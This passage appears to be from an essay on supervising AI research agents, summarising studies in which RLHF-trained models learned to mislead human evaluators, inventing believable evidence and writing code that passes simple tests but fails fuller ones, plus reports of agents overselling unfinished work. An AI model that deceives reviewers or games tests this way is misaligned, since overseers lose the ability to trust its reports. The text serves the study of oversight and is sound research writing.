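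Any of these remedies could make research more persuasive without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when developers train models on human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in the main training.

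The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

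| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

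The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but on these models it did little better than guessing. Training on the true answers made the models more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

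The study used small models and rewarded them for passing two easy tests, a crude reward that makes this kind of failure more likely. Someone reviewing an agent's research may have days instead of minutes and can rerun the experiments. The study is good evidence that approval and accuracy can diverge during ordinary training, but weak evidence of how often today's research agents mislead careful reviewers.

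More recent agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work, as they did in Epoch AI's test. Bowkis and colleagues also cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and agents that oversell unfinished work. More capable models also don't necessarily reason more clearly. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how often weaker models got the right answer when given progressively longer openings of stronger models' reasoning. Across 84,396 samples from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly on this measure.

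A judge can also reach the right verdict without understanding what went wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on helping people supervise AI measures only whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects an answer. That was all the contractors in the prover-verifier study had to do. A judge who rejects a bad solution for the wrong reason may accept the next bad one. To test whether judges reject solutions for the right reason, Recchia and colleagues collected solutions in which experts had marked the errors. Some of their examples are arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its faults.

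Rewarding only correct answers made solutions unreadable in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, while rewarding approval made wrong answers more convincing in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment. The prover-verifier game avoids both problems by rewarding a helpful solution for being convincing only if it is correct. However, the game can't penalise a convincing mistake in fuzzy research, because nobody has the correct answers.

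A laboratory could at least test whether legibility training helps human reviewers find errors. It could plant known errors in a set of research papers, have the trained agents rewrite half of them for clarity without removing the errors, and give all the papers to reviewers. If the training helps, reviewers should find more of the errors in the rewritten papers. If they find fewer and approve more of those papers, the agents have learned to persuade reviewers.
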